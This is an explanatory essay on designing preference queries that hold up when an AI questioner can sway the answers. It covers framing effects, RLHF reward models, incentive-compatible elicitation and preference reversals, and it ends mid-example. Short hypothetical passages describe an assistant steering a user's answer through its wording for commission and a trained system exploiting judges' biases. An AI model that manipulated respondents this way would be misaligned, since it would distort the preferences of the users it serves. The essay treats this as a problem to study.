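# Robust preference queries when the AI that asks can influence the answers

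## How a question can change the answer it asks for

A preference query asks a person for a ranking, rating, choice or stated goal that a system will then act on. AI developers rely heavily on these queries because nobody can write down exact rules for a helpful reply or a good travel plan, so systems learn from people's answers instead. The questioner chooses the query's wording, its options and their order, and each of those choices can change what the respondent says. The questioner is now often an AI system, which gives it some control over the answers it collects.

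The simplest everyday form of preference query is a comparison. Users of Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models, occasionally see two replies to their prompt side by side and pick the one they like better. Under its *Feedback* policy, Google records the vote together with the conversation and both replies, so that it can see what the user was choosing between.

A clarifying question comes before the work instead of after it. Anthropic gives developers a tool that lets its Claude models pause mid-task and ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. Claude writes the questions and the options. Developers cannot add their own questions to this exchange, and users can type a different answer only if the developer has provided for it. Answering clarifying questions can also affect how carefully people check the result. *Is That Clear?*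 (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people in which those who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the recommendation that followed and more often accepted it unchanged, including its mistakes.

An interview about goals gives the interviewer the most freedom in what to ask and the respondent the most freedom in how to answer. In December 2025 a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI, using a fixed list of questions and follow-ups adapted to each reply. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, many respondents began with productivity but named other priorities, such as more time with family instead of automated e-mail, once the interviewer asked what that productivity would make possible. Anthropic treats the later answer as the real one. It may be, but people who have to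 explain what faster e-mail is for will probably name a nobler goal. Anthropic also acknowledges that asking for positive visions before concerns may have led people to dwell on the positive.

### How a model learns from the answers

Many of these answers shape how a model behaves towards everyone who uses it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards what people rated highly or chose. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. About an hour of such answers was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to score with a hand-written rule.

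At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a general-purpose language model in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's own outputs for the same prompt. The team fitted a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
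3. The language model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely.

Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and acknowledged that the resulting model followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers, rather than human values more broadly. Models generated the options in the ranking step, so part of the query came from a language model even though people set up the task.

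The usual reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give every reply a score, r. The probability that a person picks reply A over reply B is then

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A developer fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding five points to every score changes no prediction.

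All of this assumes that the scores exist before anyone asks. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that every prompt-reply pair has an unobserved reward, which the analyst infers from comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this as a formal assumption and lists ways in which people violate it, including by having cyclic preferences. For example, someone might usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different attribute stands out in each pair. The scores would then have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

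A statistician can answer that the score only summarises how often people choose each option and need not correspond to anything in their heads. Christiano and colleagues come close to this reading when they treat the reward as a latent factor that explains the judgments. The reading is reasonable, but a summary of choices that holds for one way of asking may fail for another.

### Incentives and frames

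Economists have mostly studied people's incentives to answer truthfully or untruthfully. An elicitation procedure is the full set of rules for asking, answering and rewarding answers, and it is incentive compatible if a respondent does best by reporting their actual preference. When three friends choose between two flights by majority vote, the procedure is incentive compatible because voting for the flight you like less can never help you and may hurt you. It is also strategyproof, meaning that honesty is best whatever the others report. If the friends instead rate each flight from 0 to 10 and book the one with the higher average, a friend who finds one flight slightly better, say 6 against 5, can gain by reporting 10 against 0.

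Psychologists have studied the question itself more closely. A frame is a way of presenting a choice that leaves the options unchanged, such as giving a survival rate of 90 per cent instead of a death rate of 10 per cent. A framing effect is a change in the answer caused only by a change of frame. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used "frame" slightly differently, to mean the decision-maker's own conception of the acts, outcomes and chances involved. They held that it depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms and habits.

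Their most famous problem concerns a disease that threatens to kill 600 people in the United States. The respondents were students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. One group read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Another group read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people would die, while under Programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

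C is the same programme as A, and D is the same as B, but the choices were very different, as the table shows. The last column gives the score of the certain programme minus the score of the gamble, calculated from the percentages with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Wording | Chose the certain programme | Chose the gamble | Implied score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 72% | 28% | +0.94 |
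| Lives lost (155 people) | 22% | 78% | −1.27 |
| Both groups pooled | 47% | 53% | −0.13 |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would have answered differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost matters a little less to them than the one before. People therefore prefer a sure gain to a gamble on a larger one, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss.

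The effect still appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people. Respondents answered the problem on a six-point scale, from strong support for the certain programme to strong support for the gamble. The average was 2.85 under the gain wording and 3.84 under the loss wording, and a later wave gave almost the same figures. Both averages are close to the answers for slight support, though, so the typical leaning may be mild. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that a risk-neutral person, who looks only at the expected number of deaths, is indifferent between the programmes, so the choices do not show how much anyone stood to lose by choosing one over the other.

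This is a problem for a system that learns from choices even if the stakes are small. A developer who used only the first wording would conclude that people want the certain programme, and one who used only the second would conclude the opposite. Pooling the answers would suggest that people are nearly indifferent, which is true of neither group. RLHF adds a further complication because the reward model scores the wording of a text as well as its content. It can learn that one description of a plan gets more votes than another description of the same plan, and training then makes the winning description more common.

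### Three ways for an answer to fail

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight, and she can choose between a £90 ticket that takes nine hours with a stop and a £210 ticket that takes three hours. The assistant asks whether she prefers a cheap flight or a short one, she answers "cheap", and the assistant stores that answer for future trips. The answer may be sound, but it can go wrong in three ways.

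She may have a preference and misreport it. Suppose she would pay £120 to save six hours. If the assistant books whatever she names, she does best to say "short". But if she suspects that it will take "short" as a sign that she can afford higher fares and stop showing her low ones, "cheap" is the safer answer. A similar incentive can arise when a developer fits one reward model to many people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites several papers to show that standard Bradley-Terry learning can give people reasons to report strategically when preferences differ between groups, much as the averaged ratings did for the three friends. People also misreport through carelessness, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by building into their model a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random.

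Or she may have no settled preference, because she has never considered what six hours of her time are worth. She sincerely answers "cheap" if the assistant offers to save her £120 and "short" if it offers to save her six hours. Rewarding honesty would help little here, since she already reports what she thinks at that moment. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering. As evidence, they cite preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

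In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They call this a non-attitude, because a routine greeting gives nobody much to have a preference about. They distinguish it from a case in which an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model. That reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the rating probably depended on which reading came to mind. These examples come from 44 repeated ratings that the researchers selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they show that the failure occurs but not how common it is. The researchers also accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly better and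 a clearly worse reply, rest on stable preferences.

Finally, the questioner may gain from one answer and steer the respondent towards it. Suppose the low-cost airline pays the assistant's operator a commission, and the assistant asks whether she wants to save £120 or pay extra for the direct flight. The question is accurate, but its wording steers her towards the cheaper flight. The assistant has an influence incentive, meaning that it gains, under its own objective, from changing the respondent's answers or preferences.

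Money is only the most obvious source of such an incentive, and nobody has to intend it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. It could then give misleading answers that exploit a judge's biases without any deliberate deception. An interest in asking is harmless in itself. The system that Christiano and colleagues built chose which clips to show, and it favoured pairs on which its several reward predictors disagreed most. It was looking for informative answers and had no stake in which clip won. (The rule was crude, and on some tasks it made learning worse.)

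In each case the assistant stores the same word, "cheap". Ghafouri and colleagues propose to check answers by repeating questions and by varying their wording and order. This would catch the user who changes her mind when the question is framed differently, but not the user who says "cheap" every time for fear of losing the low fares, or an assistant that slants every version in the same direction. One failure can also lead to another. Steering is easiest when the user has not made up her mind, and a user who notices the steering has a new reason to distort her answers.

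### Four views of what a robust query requires

Researchers disagree about which of these failures is fundamental, and so about the remedy.

- On one view people do have preferences, and a procedure that makes truthful answers pay will bring them out, as the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure tries to do by setting a person's stated value against a random price.
- On another, people form many preferences while they answer, so a good query has to help them think and has to test whether the answer holds up under other frames.
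- A further group locates the problem in the questioner's objective and wants to design systems that gain nothing by moving the answer.
- Others hold that no question is free of influence, and that the practical task is to measure the influence and keep it within limits.

The case for incentives depends on whether people report accurately when rewarded for accuracy, and on whether they distort their answers when they know an AI system will learn from them. Those who worry about the questioner doubt that a truthful procedure stays truthful when the party running it has a stake in the result. How urgent that worry is depends on whether AI systems actually influence the answers they collect. Anyone who hopes to limit that influence has to distinguish help from manipulation.

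## The view that incentives can bring out true preferences

Economists who think incentives can bring out true preferences treat people's frequent inconsistent answers as mistakes. They expect fewer of these mistakes when people have an incentive to answer carefully and are familiar with the task. Charles Plott, an experimental economist at the California Institute of Technology, made this argument in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) and called it the discovered preference hypothesis. According to Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott holds that each person has coherent preferences, which biases can hide when the task is unfamiliar. In Plott's account, rationality is a "process of discovery" through which people with enough incentive and experience arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying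 preferences.

If Plott is right, the disease problem proves little, because the students who answered it had nothing to gain or lose from their choices and no practice in making them. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, discuss the surveys that governments use to put a value on public goods. On this view, the anomalies would be errors in the preferences people state, and standard theory could still be right about their true preferences. Plott concedes in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, and says that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

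In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people normally correct such anomalies when they notice them, which is close to Plott's position. But in a 1996 reply to Plott, Kahneman objected to explaining good decisions by rational choice and only bad ones by psychology. He compared this to studying eyesight by explaining illusions and taking accurate vision for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, for example, because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day.

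Kahneman also described to Sugden two informal observations of people who saw both versions of a problem. In one version of the first problem, a person has lost a theatre ticket and must decide whether to buy another. In the other, the person has lost the same amount in cash and must decide whether to buy a ticket at all. People who saw the lost-ticket version first often switched from not buying to buying when they saw the lost-cash version, while people who saw the lost-cash version first chose to buy in both. They seemed to regard one answer as the better expression of what they wanted, as Plott would predict. With the disease problem, people who saw their own conflicting choices were "dumbfounded", and neither answer struck them as the true one. Reflection therefore helps some people discover a preference, but in some cases people may not have one.

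### A random price that makes honesty pay

In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a procedure that gives people a reason to state what something is worth to them. Suppose a respondent would pay at most v for a mug. The BDM procedure has three steps:

1. She states a bid, b, knowing how the rest of the procedure works.
2. A random device draws a price, p.
3. If p is below her bid, she buys the mug at price p. If p is above it, she pays nothing and gets nothing.

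Her bid decides whether she buys but doesn't affect the price. In an ordinary negotiation she would gain by understating her value, because a lower offer might get her a lower price. Here a lower bid can only lose her a purchase.

To see that the best bid is exactly v, write f(p) for the probability density of the price. When she buys, she gains v − p, and she buys at every price from 0 up to her bid. Her expected gain is therefore

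G(b) = ∫₀ᵇ (v − p) f(p) dp.

Raising the bid b slightly adds purchases at prices near b, so the slope of the expected gain is (v − b) f(b). This slope is positive when b is below v and negative when b is above v, so the expected gain is greatest at b = v, as long as prices near v are possible.

Suppose the mug is worth £6 to her and every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely. Then f(p) = 1/10 and G(b) = (6b − b²/2)/10, which gives these results:

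| Bid | Expected gain | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| £4 | £1.60 | She misses the mug at prices between £4 and £6 |
| £6 | £1.80 | Nothing |
| £8 | £1.60 | She pays more than £6 at prices between £6 and £8 |

Each wrong bid changes the outcome one time in five, and then costs her £1 on average, which accounts for the missing 20p. A bid of £6 leaves her at least as well off as any other bid, whatever price comes up, so the argument does not depend on her attitude to risk or on the spread of prices.

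The price has to be uncertain. Goethe tried a similar scheme in 1797, when he left a sealed minimum price with his lawyer and asked a publisher to bid for his new poem, *Hermann and Dorothea*. If the bid reached the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum, and otherwise there would be no sale. But the lawyer told the publisher the minimum. A publisher who knows the price can safely bid just that amount, so Goethe could not find out how much more the poem was worth to the publisher.

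The procedure also gives people only a weak reason to be precise. In the mug example, a bid wrong by £1 costs 5p on average, and one wrong by 50p costs just over a penny. *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation* (Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman, 2024) traces this point to the economist Glenn Harrison, who calculated that people in auction and BDM experiments lost very little by bidding wrongly. A respondent who misunderstands the rules may therefore never lose enough money to notice the mistake.

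### Paying for one choice out of many

An AI system learning someone's tastes will ask more than one question. Giving the person everything she chose makes every answer count, but it can also give her a reason to misreport her preferences. *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, a set of lecture slides by Healy, gives an example. The first question offers an apple or a left shoe, and the second offers a banana or a right shoe. If she prefers fruit to a single shoe, an honest answer is the fruit both times. But if she would like a pair of shoes even more than the two pieces of fruit, she does best to pick the shoes.

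| Her answers | If she receives both | If a coin selects the first question | If a coin selects the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and banana (her true choices) | Two pieces of fruit | Apple | Banana |
| Left shoe and right shoe | A pair of shoes | One left shoe | One right shoe |

If a coin flip decides which one of her answers counts, she can never receive the pair, so she has no reason to pretend. Ohio State University, where Healy works, describes a financial version of the problem. A risk-averse person might choose a risky stock over a safe treasury bill in every question, because a mix of different stocks is less risky than any one of them. Paying for only one of the choices removes that reason, because the person can no longer end up with the mix.

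Azrieli, Chambers and Healy worked out in 2018 exactly when this method is incentive compatible. Knowing how a person ranks apples and shoes does not tell us how she ranks bundles of them, or gambles between them, so any payment rule for several questions needs an assumption about that further ranking. Without one, an experiment is incentive compatible only if it asks a single question and gives the person what she picked.

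Random payment relies on the assumption of monotonicity. When two gambles depend on the same random draw, monotonicity means that a person prefers the one whose prize is at least as good for every outcome of the draw and better for some. Truthful answers always produce the preferred gamble. If she answers question three untruthfully, for example, she gets a worse prize when the draw selects that question and the same prize otherwise.

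If monotonicity holds, honesty is therefore best when the experimenter pays for one randomly drawn choice. The theorem also shows that this is the only incentive-compatible rule if monotonicity is all the experimenter assumes, although she has slightly more freedom when the answers to some questions settle the answers to others, and can always add a chance of a fixed prize. A matching theorem shows that paying for every choice is the only incentive-compatible rule if the experimenter assumes only that a person's favourite items also make up her favourite bundle, which the shoe example violates. In a 2011 survey that Healy reports, 56 per cent of experimenters paid for every decision and 25 per cent for one at random.

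Monotonicity can fail. A mother with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright, because the toss is fair. Showing questions together causes a more practical problem. In an experiment by Brown and Healy, people chose between a safer and a riskier option in each row of a list. In row 14, 52 per cent took the riskier option when any row might determine their payment, compared with 70 per cent when they knew that only row 14 counted. The difference almost disappeared, at 59 and 56 per cent, when the rows appeared on separate screens in random order. The theorem gives the right payment rule, but whether its assumption of monotonicity holds depends partly on how the questions are laid out.

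It is less clear how much the payment rule matters in practice. Drichoutis and colleagues asked people to name a selling price for a card with a fixed cash value, so the researchers knew the correct answer. Errors were about the same whether people were paid for every round, one round or none. In a separate experiment with pairs of gambles, people chose more cautiously when they were paid for every choice and neither option was a sure amount, so random payment does guard against a real distortion, at least for some kinds of question.

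### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

An opinion or a report of a past experience cannot end in a purchase as a BDM bid can, and the questioner cannot look up the right answer and pay for accuracy. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be. The method gives a high score to answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted.

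Suppose 30 per cent of people give an answer that the group predicted 20 per cent would give. The score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

ln(0.30 / 0.20) = ln 1.5 ≈ +0.41.

The other 70 per cent gave an answer that the group expected 80 per cent to give, so they score ln(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because people underestimated its share. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, which gives people a reason to predict honestly also. With many respondents, the predicted share is the geometric mean of the individual predictions.

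The incentive can favour the truth because people can treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. *Collective Revelation* illustrates the method with a question about whether someone prefers red or white wine. To put numbers on this example, suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 20 per cent or 60 per cent of the population prefers red. By Bayes' rule, someone who prefers red then gives the higher figure a probability of 75 per cent and expects half the population to share her taste. Someone who prefers white gives it a probability of one third and expects a third of the population to prefer red.

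The red drinker therefore expects red to be more common than the group as a whole will predict, and the white drinker expects the same of white. If the group is large and everyone else is honest, their expected scores are:

| True preference | Expected score for answering "red" | Expected score for answering "white" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| White | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Each does best by telling the truth, including a red drinker who suspects that she is in a minority.

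The calculation depends on strong assumptions. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how common each taste is, their tastes must behave like independent draws from the population, and they must update their beliefs correctly. The argument would not apply to a wine merchant who already knows from sales figures how many people drink red, because she would learn nothing from her own taste.

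The method is also not strategyproof, because honesty is best only if the others are honest. If everyone who prefers red wrote "white", everyone who prefers white wrote "red", and all of them adjusted their predictions to match, every score would stay the same and nobody would gain by switching back to the truth. Everyone could also write "red" and predict that everyone else will. They would all score zero, because the answer would be exactly as common as predicted. That is worse than the honest scores in the table, and the questioner would learn nothing.

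*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a general problem for peer prediction, the family of methods that reward people by comparing their reports. Under some older methods, people could earn more by coordinating on uninformative answers than by telling the truth. The chapter also describes a newer approach by Kong and Schoenebeck, which pays each person according to how much information their report carries about another person's report. Random or careless answers lower that amount, and scrambling an honest answer cannot raise it. Under the right conditions, honesty then earns more than any other joint strategy except consistently swapping labels, which comparing reports cannot detect.

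Some evidence suggests that the truth serum works on real people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies in which people said whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. The invented items made it possible to catch false claims, but a questioner has no such check on a claim to prefer red wine, so these studies only indirectly support using the method for tastes.

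### Whether mistakes disappear with practice

The best-known evidence for the discovered preference hypothesis concerns buying and selling prices. In many experiments, people who own a mug ask for more money to sell it than other people will pay to buy one. Psychologists often explain this as an endowment effect, meaning that people value the mug more because they own it. If so, the mug has no single value v for a BDM bid to reveal, because the answer depends on whether the questioner asks for a buying price or a selling price.

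Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, suspected that subjects had misunderstood the experiments. A novice who treats a BDM question like a negotiation will bid low as a buyer and ask too much as a seller, which produces a gap without any endowment effect. Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately, including an incentive-compatible procedure, training and anonymity. The gap for mugs disappeared, but it returned when they used the procedures of the studies that had reported it.

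This strongly supports Plott, because the same goods produced different results depending on how well people understood the task. But Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a comment of the same name, pointed to data from the same study that Plott and Zeiler had left out of the article. In those data, a significant gap persisted when people bought and sold lotteries, even with the same precautions. Isoni and colleagues then ran new experiments and again found no gap for mugs and a lasting one for lotteries. In *Endowment effect theory, subject misconceptions and enhancement effect theory* (2010), Plott and Zeiler replied that they had set out to study consumption goods such as mugs and candy bars, and that the gap for these "can be turned on and off". That is a fair defence of the original article, but it doesn't explain the lottery gap. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to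 pay–willingness to accept gap*, later reported that they failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's findings, which makes even the result for mugs less secure.

Another way to test the hypothesis is to let people practise and see where their answers end up. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, offered to pay 200 students at the University of East Anglia to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a soft drink. After tasting a sample, each student joined a market of five or seven people and stated how much money they would need to drink a larger glass. The middle figure became the market price, and anyone who had asked for less drank the glass and received that price. Each market ran for six rounds.

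Because Tufano assigned students to markets at random, the average asking price should have been about the same in every market. If practice reveals a stable dislike of the drink, the averages should also have stayed close together. Differences between markets accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in asking prices in the first round, no more than chance would produce, but for 57 per cent by the sixth. Even with money at stake, practice moved the students in each market towards the price they saw there, although other people's prices gave them no reason to find the drink any more or less unpleasant.

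An unfamiliar and unpleasant drink is a hard case for the hypothesis, and Tufano notes that another experiment, by Braga and colleagues, found no significant drift of this kind. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence mixed and cite several experiments in which choices became more rational with experience. Sugden, who ran some of the tests, reports that violations of standard theory often persisted through repeated experience with real rewards. Incentives and practice clearly remove some errors. But answers can also become stable because people have settled on a cue from their surroundings, and a questioner who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether they reflect true preferences or such a cue.

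### Incentive compatibility in work on AI

Some AI researchers have proposed incentive compatibility as a tool for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two AI agents that each want as much cake as possible and a human who wants an equal division. If one agent cuts the cake and the other chooses first, the cutter gets the most cake by making the pieces equal. The human gets an equal division without changing what either agent wants. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could search automatically for such rules in other settings.

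Their example puts the incentives on the AI agents, whereas Plott and Prelec put them on the person who answers. It also assumes that someone already knows what the human wants, which is what a preference query has to find out.

*Aggregation* comes closer to the problem of asking, because it considers annotators who answer strategically. Part of its remedy is to change how developers combine answers. Suppose three annotators want a chatbot's replies to be 100, 200 and 600 words long, and the developer trains it towards the average, 300. The third annotator can raise the average to 600 by asking for 1,500. If the developer uses the median instead, the target is 200 words and exaggerating doesn't change it.

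The median is strategyproof here because each person has one favourite length and likes replies less the further they are from it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that without some restriction like this on preferences, the only strategyproof way to choose among three or more possible outcomes is to let one person decide. A developer who trains a single model for many users therefore cannot expect to find a rule that makes everyone honest about everything.

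Rewards can also fail in a simpler way, by rewarding careless work almost as well as careful work. In a study of students who graded one another's work, Hartline and colleagues found that a student could give everybody 80 per cent and still get 96 per cent for accuracy. They redesigned the scoring to widen the gap between careful and lazy graders. An AI developer who paid annotators for agreeing with one another would face much the same problem, because annotators can agree without reading the replies.

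### When there is nothing to hand over

Incentive methods work most easily when the questioner can deliver what the respondent chose. An AI assistant could use BDM to find out what a user would pay for a direct flight, if it could sell her one at a random price. It could not do the same for the goals that people mentioned in Anthropic's interviews, such as more time with family. Nobody can deliver that by the end of the session, because it depends on many later decisions and may take years.

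One response is to carry out only a few of the choices people make. Drichoutis and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ahles and colleagues, in which people valued goods about the same whether their decision had a 100, 10 or 1 per cent chance of being carried out. People whose answers were hypothetical gave higher values. An assistant might therefore get honest answers about expensive choices while delivering very few of them. It must still be able to deliver any of those choices, so the method lowers the cost of rewards but doesn't help with goals the assistant can't deliver, such as a better family life.

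A more promising response is to replace the broad question with concrete ones. The assistant could ask whether a user would pay £40 for a later train so that she can have dinner at home, or give up a client meeting for a school play, instead of asking how much she values time with her family. It could then pick one of her choices at random and carry it out. This gives her a good reason to answer each question honestly, but the assistant still has to infer her broader goal from the answers, and the incentive does not apply to that inference. She may well choose the dinner and still disagree with what the assistant concludes about her career.

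Random payment also works poorly with a system that learns from the answers. The method works because only one answer has consequences. An assistant that uses all ten answers to plan someone's travel for the next year gives them all consequences, which brings back the problem of the shoes. A user who has said yes to two expensive trips may say no to a third that she would like, so that the assistant doesn't conclude that she never minds the cost. The assistant could remove that incentive by ignoring nine of the answers, but then it would have little reason to ask the questions.

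The truth serum works without delivering anything, since it can reward people with money or points. But it requires many people to answer the same question and to hold similar beliefs about how the answers will turn out. A survey of 80,000 users could meet the first condition, but a private conversation about what one person wants from her life cannot, because her goals may have no counterpart in anyone else's answers.

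Someone who shares Plott's view could reply that users already have enough incentive to describe their goals accurately, because the assistant acts on what they tell it. This is plausible for requests with quick results, such as a restaurant booking, where users can see what their answers led to and correct them the next time. They get much less practice with broad goals. Few people choose a career or a place to live often enough to learn from their mistakes, and by the time users see the results, the assistant's advice may have changed what they want.

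## The view that preferences are formed while answering

An incentive can bring out a preference only if the person already has one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff, John Payne and James Bettman have argued that on many questions people don't. According to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of Slovic's position, nobody has a complete ranking of options before being asked. People build an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant, and the question affects which considerations those are. Fischhoff accepted that people have some basic values and firm views on familiar matters, but thought they have to work out what those values imply for anything new. Payne and Bettman studied how people form their answers. People use shortcuts because their time and attention are limited, and different forms of question make different shortcuts convenient.

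Few researchers think people form every preference while answering. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say most researchers hold a middle position, that people construct preferences mainly when they are new to a kind of choice. Plott also expects answers to settle with experience, but researchers disagree about why they do. If experience uncovers a preference people already had, they should reach the same answer regardless of which questions they met along the way. If people construct their preferences, different early questions might have led them to settle just as firmly on a different answer.

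### A choice and a price that disagree

The best-known evidence for construction is preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

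Suppose a student says she would rather play the safer of two bets. About an hour later, the experimenter shows her each bet on its own, tells her she owns a ticket to play it, and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell the ticket. She asks $4 for the safer bet and $7 for the riskier one. She chose the bet she priced lower, so no single pair of values for the bets explains both her choice and her prices.

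In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students (73 per cent) later put a higher price on the other bet every time they had chosen the safer bet in a pair. They were not indifferent between the bets. On a four-point scale of how strongly they preferred the safer bet, students averaged 3.10 when their prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

Careless mistakes would also produce some contradictions. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that, on the assumptions closest to their data, mistakes alone should make the two kinds of contradiction equally common. They were far from equal:

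| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, real bets, selling prices under BDM | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people process the same information differently when pricing a bet than when choosing between two. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win, because it is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. She usually adjusts too little. In the first experiment, people priced the riskier bets an average of $3.56 above their average result, and the safer bets 7 cents below. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature.

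The second experiment supports this account more directly, because it used 49 pairs of bets with varying wins and losses. The difference between the possible losses strongly predicted which bet people chose (a correlation of 0.82) but not their prices. The ratio between the possible wins predicted which bet they priced higher (0.55) but not which they chose (−0.03). One student said afterwards that choosing and bidding had given him "two different perspectives on the problem".

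Contradictions like these can cost money. A student whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed chose the safer of two bets three times, but ended up pricing it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. The experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would then own neither bet and be 150 points poorer. Of the 11 students who heard about their reversals in interviews, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after the experimenter explained this trick, and two refused to change any. Plott could say that the nine had discovered their preferences, but some may have given in, because the experimenter pushed harder the longer a student resisted.

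Lichtenstein and Slovic defended the students' rough methods, arguing that they save effort and usually work well enough unless someone has designed the situation to exploit them. An AI system that chooses how to ask may create such a situation.

### Real money and the limits of BDM

Economists had good reason to doubt these results, because most of the students had played for imaginary money and the group that played for real money was tiny. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, therefore ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". This is the same Plott who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. The two economists paid people according to their decisions and changed the method in several other ways, but the reversals remained. If anything, payment made reversals more common,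 though this depends on how one measures them.

The result counts against the view that weak incentives cause the anomalies. It does not settle whether people lack stable preferences, because the way experimenters measure prices might cause the anomalies instead. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Starmer, Loomes and Sugden, 1991) lists both the pricing procedure and the random selection of one decision for payment among the possible causes.

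Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed how the procedure itself could cause preference reversals. BDM gives the owner of a mug a simple reason to be honest, but when the item for sale is a bet, the owner's stated price places her in a larger gamble. A random draw decides whether she sells and for how much, and if she keeps the bet, another draw decides what she wins. Expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of risky choice, holds that people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. A person who fits the theory can ignore the larger gamble, and her best price is the sure sum she finds exactly as good as the bet. Karni and Safra proved that the design used in many reversal experiments reveals this sum only for such people.

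Suppose a cautious woman evaluates a gamble by squaring the chance of winning at least a given amount, so that a 50 per cent chance counts as 25 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 81 per cent, while a certainty keeps its full weight. The random price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10, and she judges the whole procedure as one gamble.

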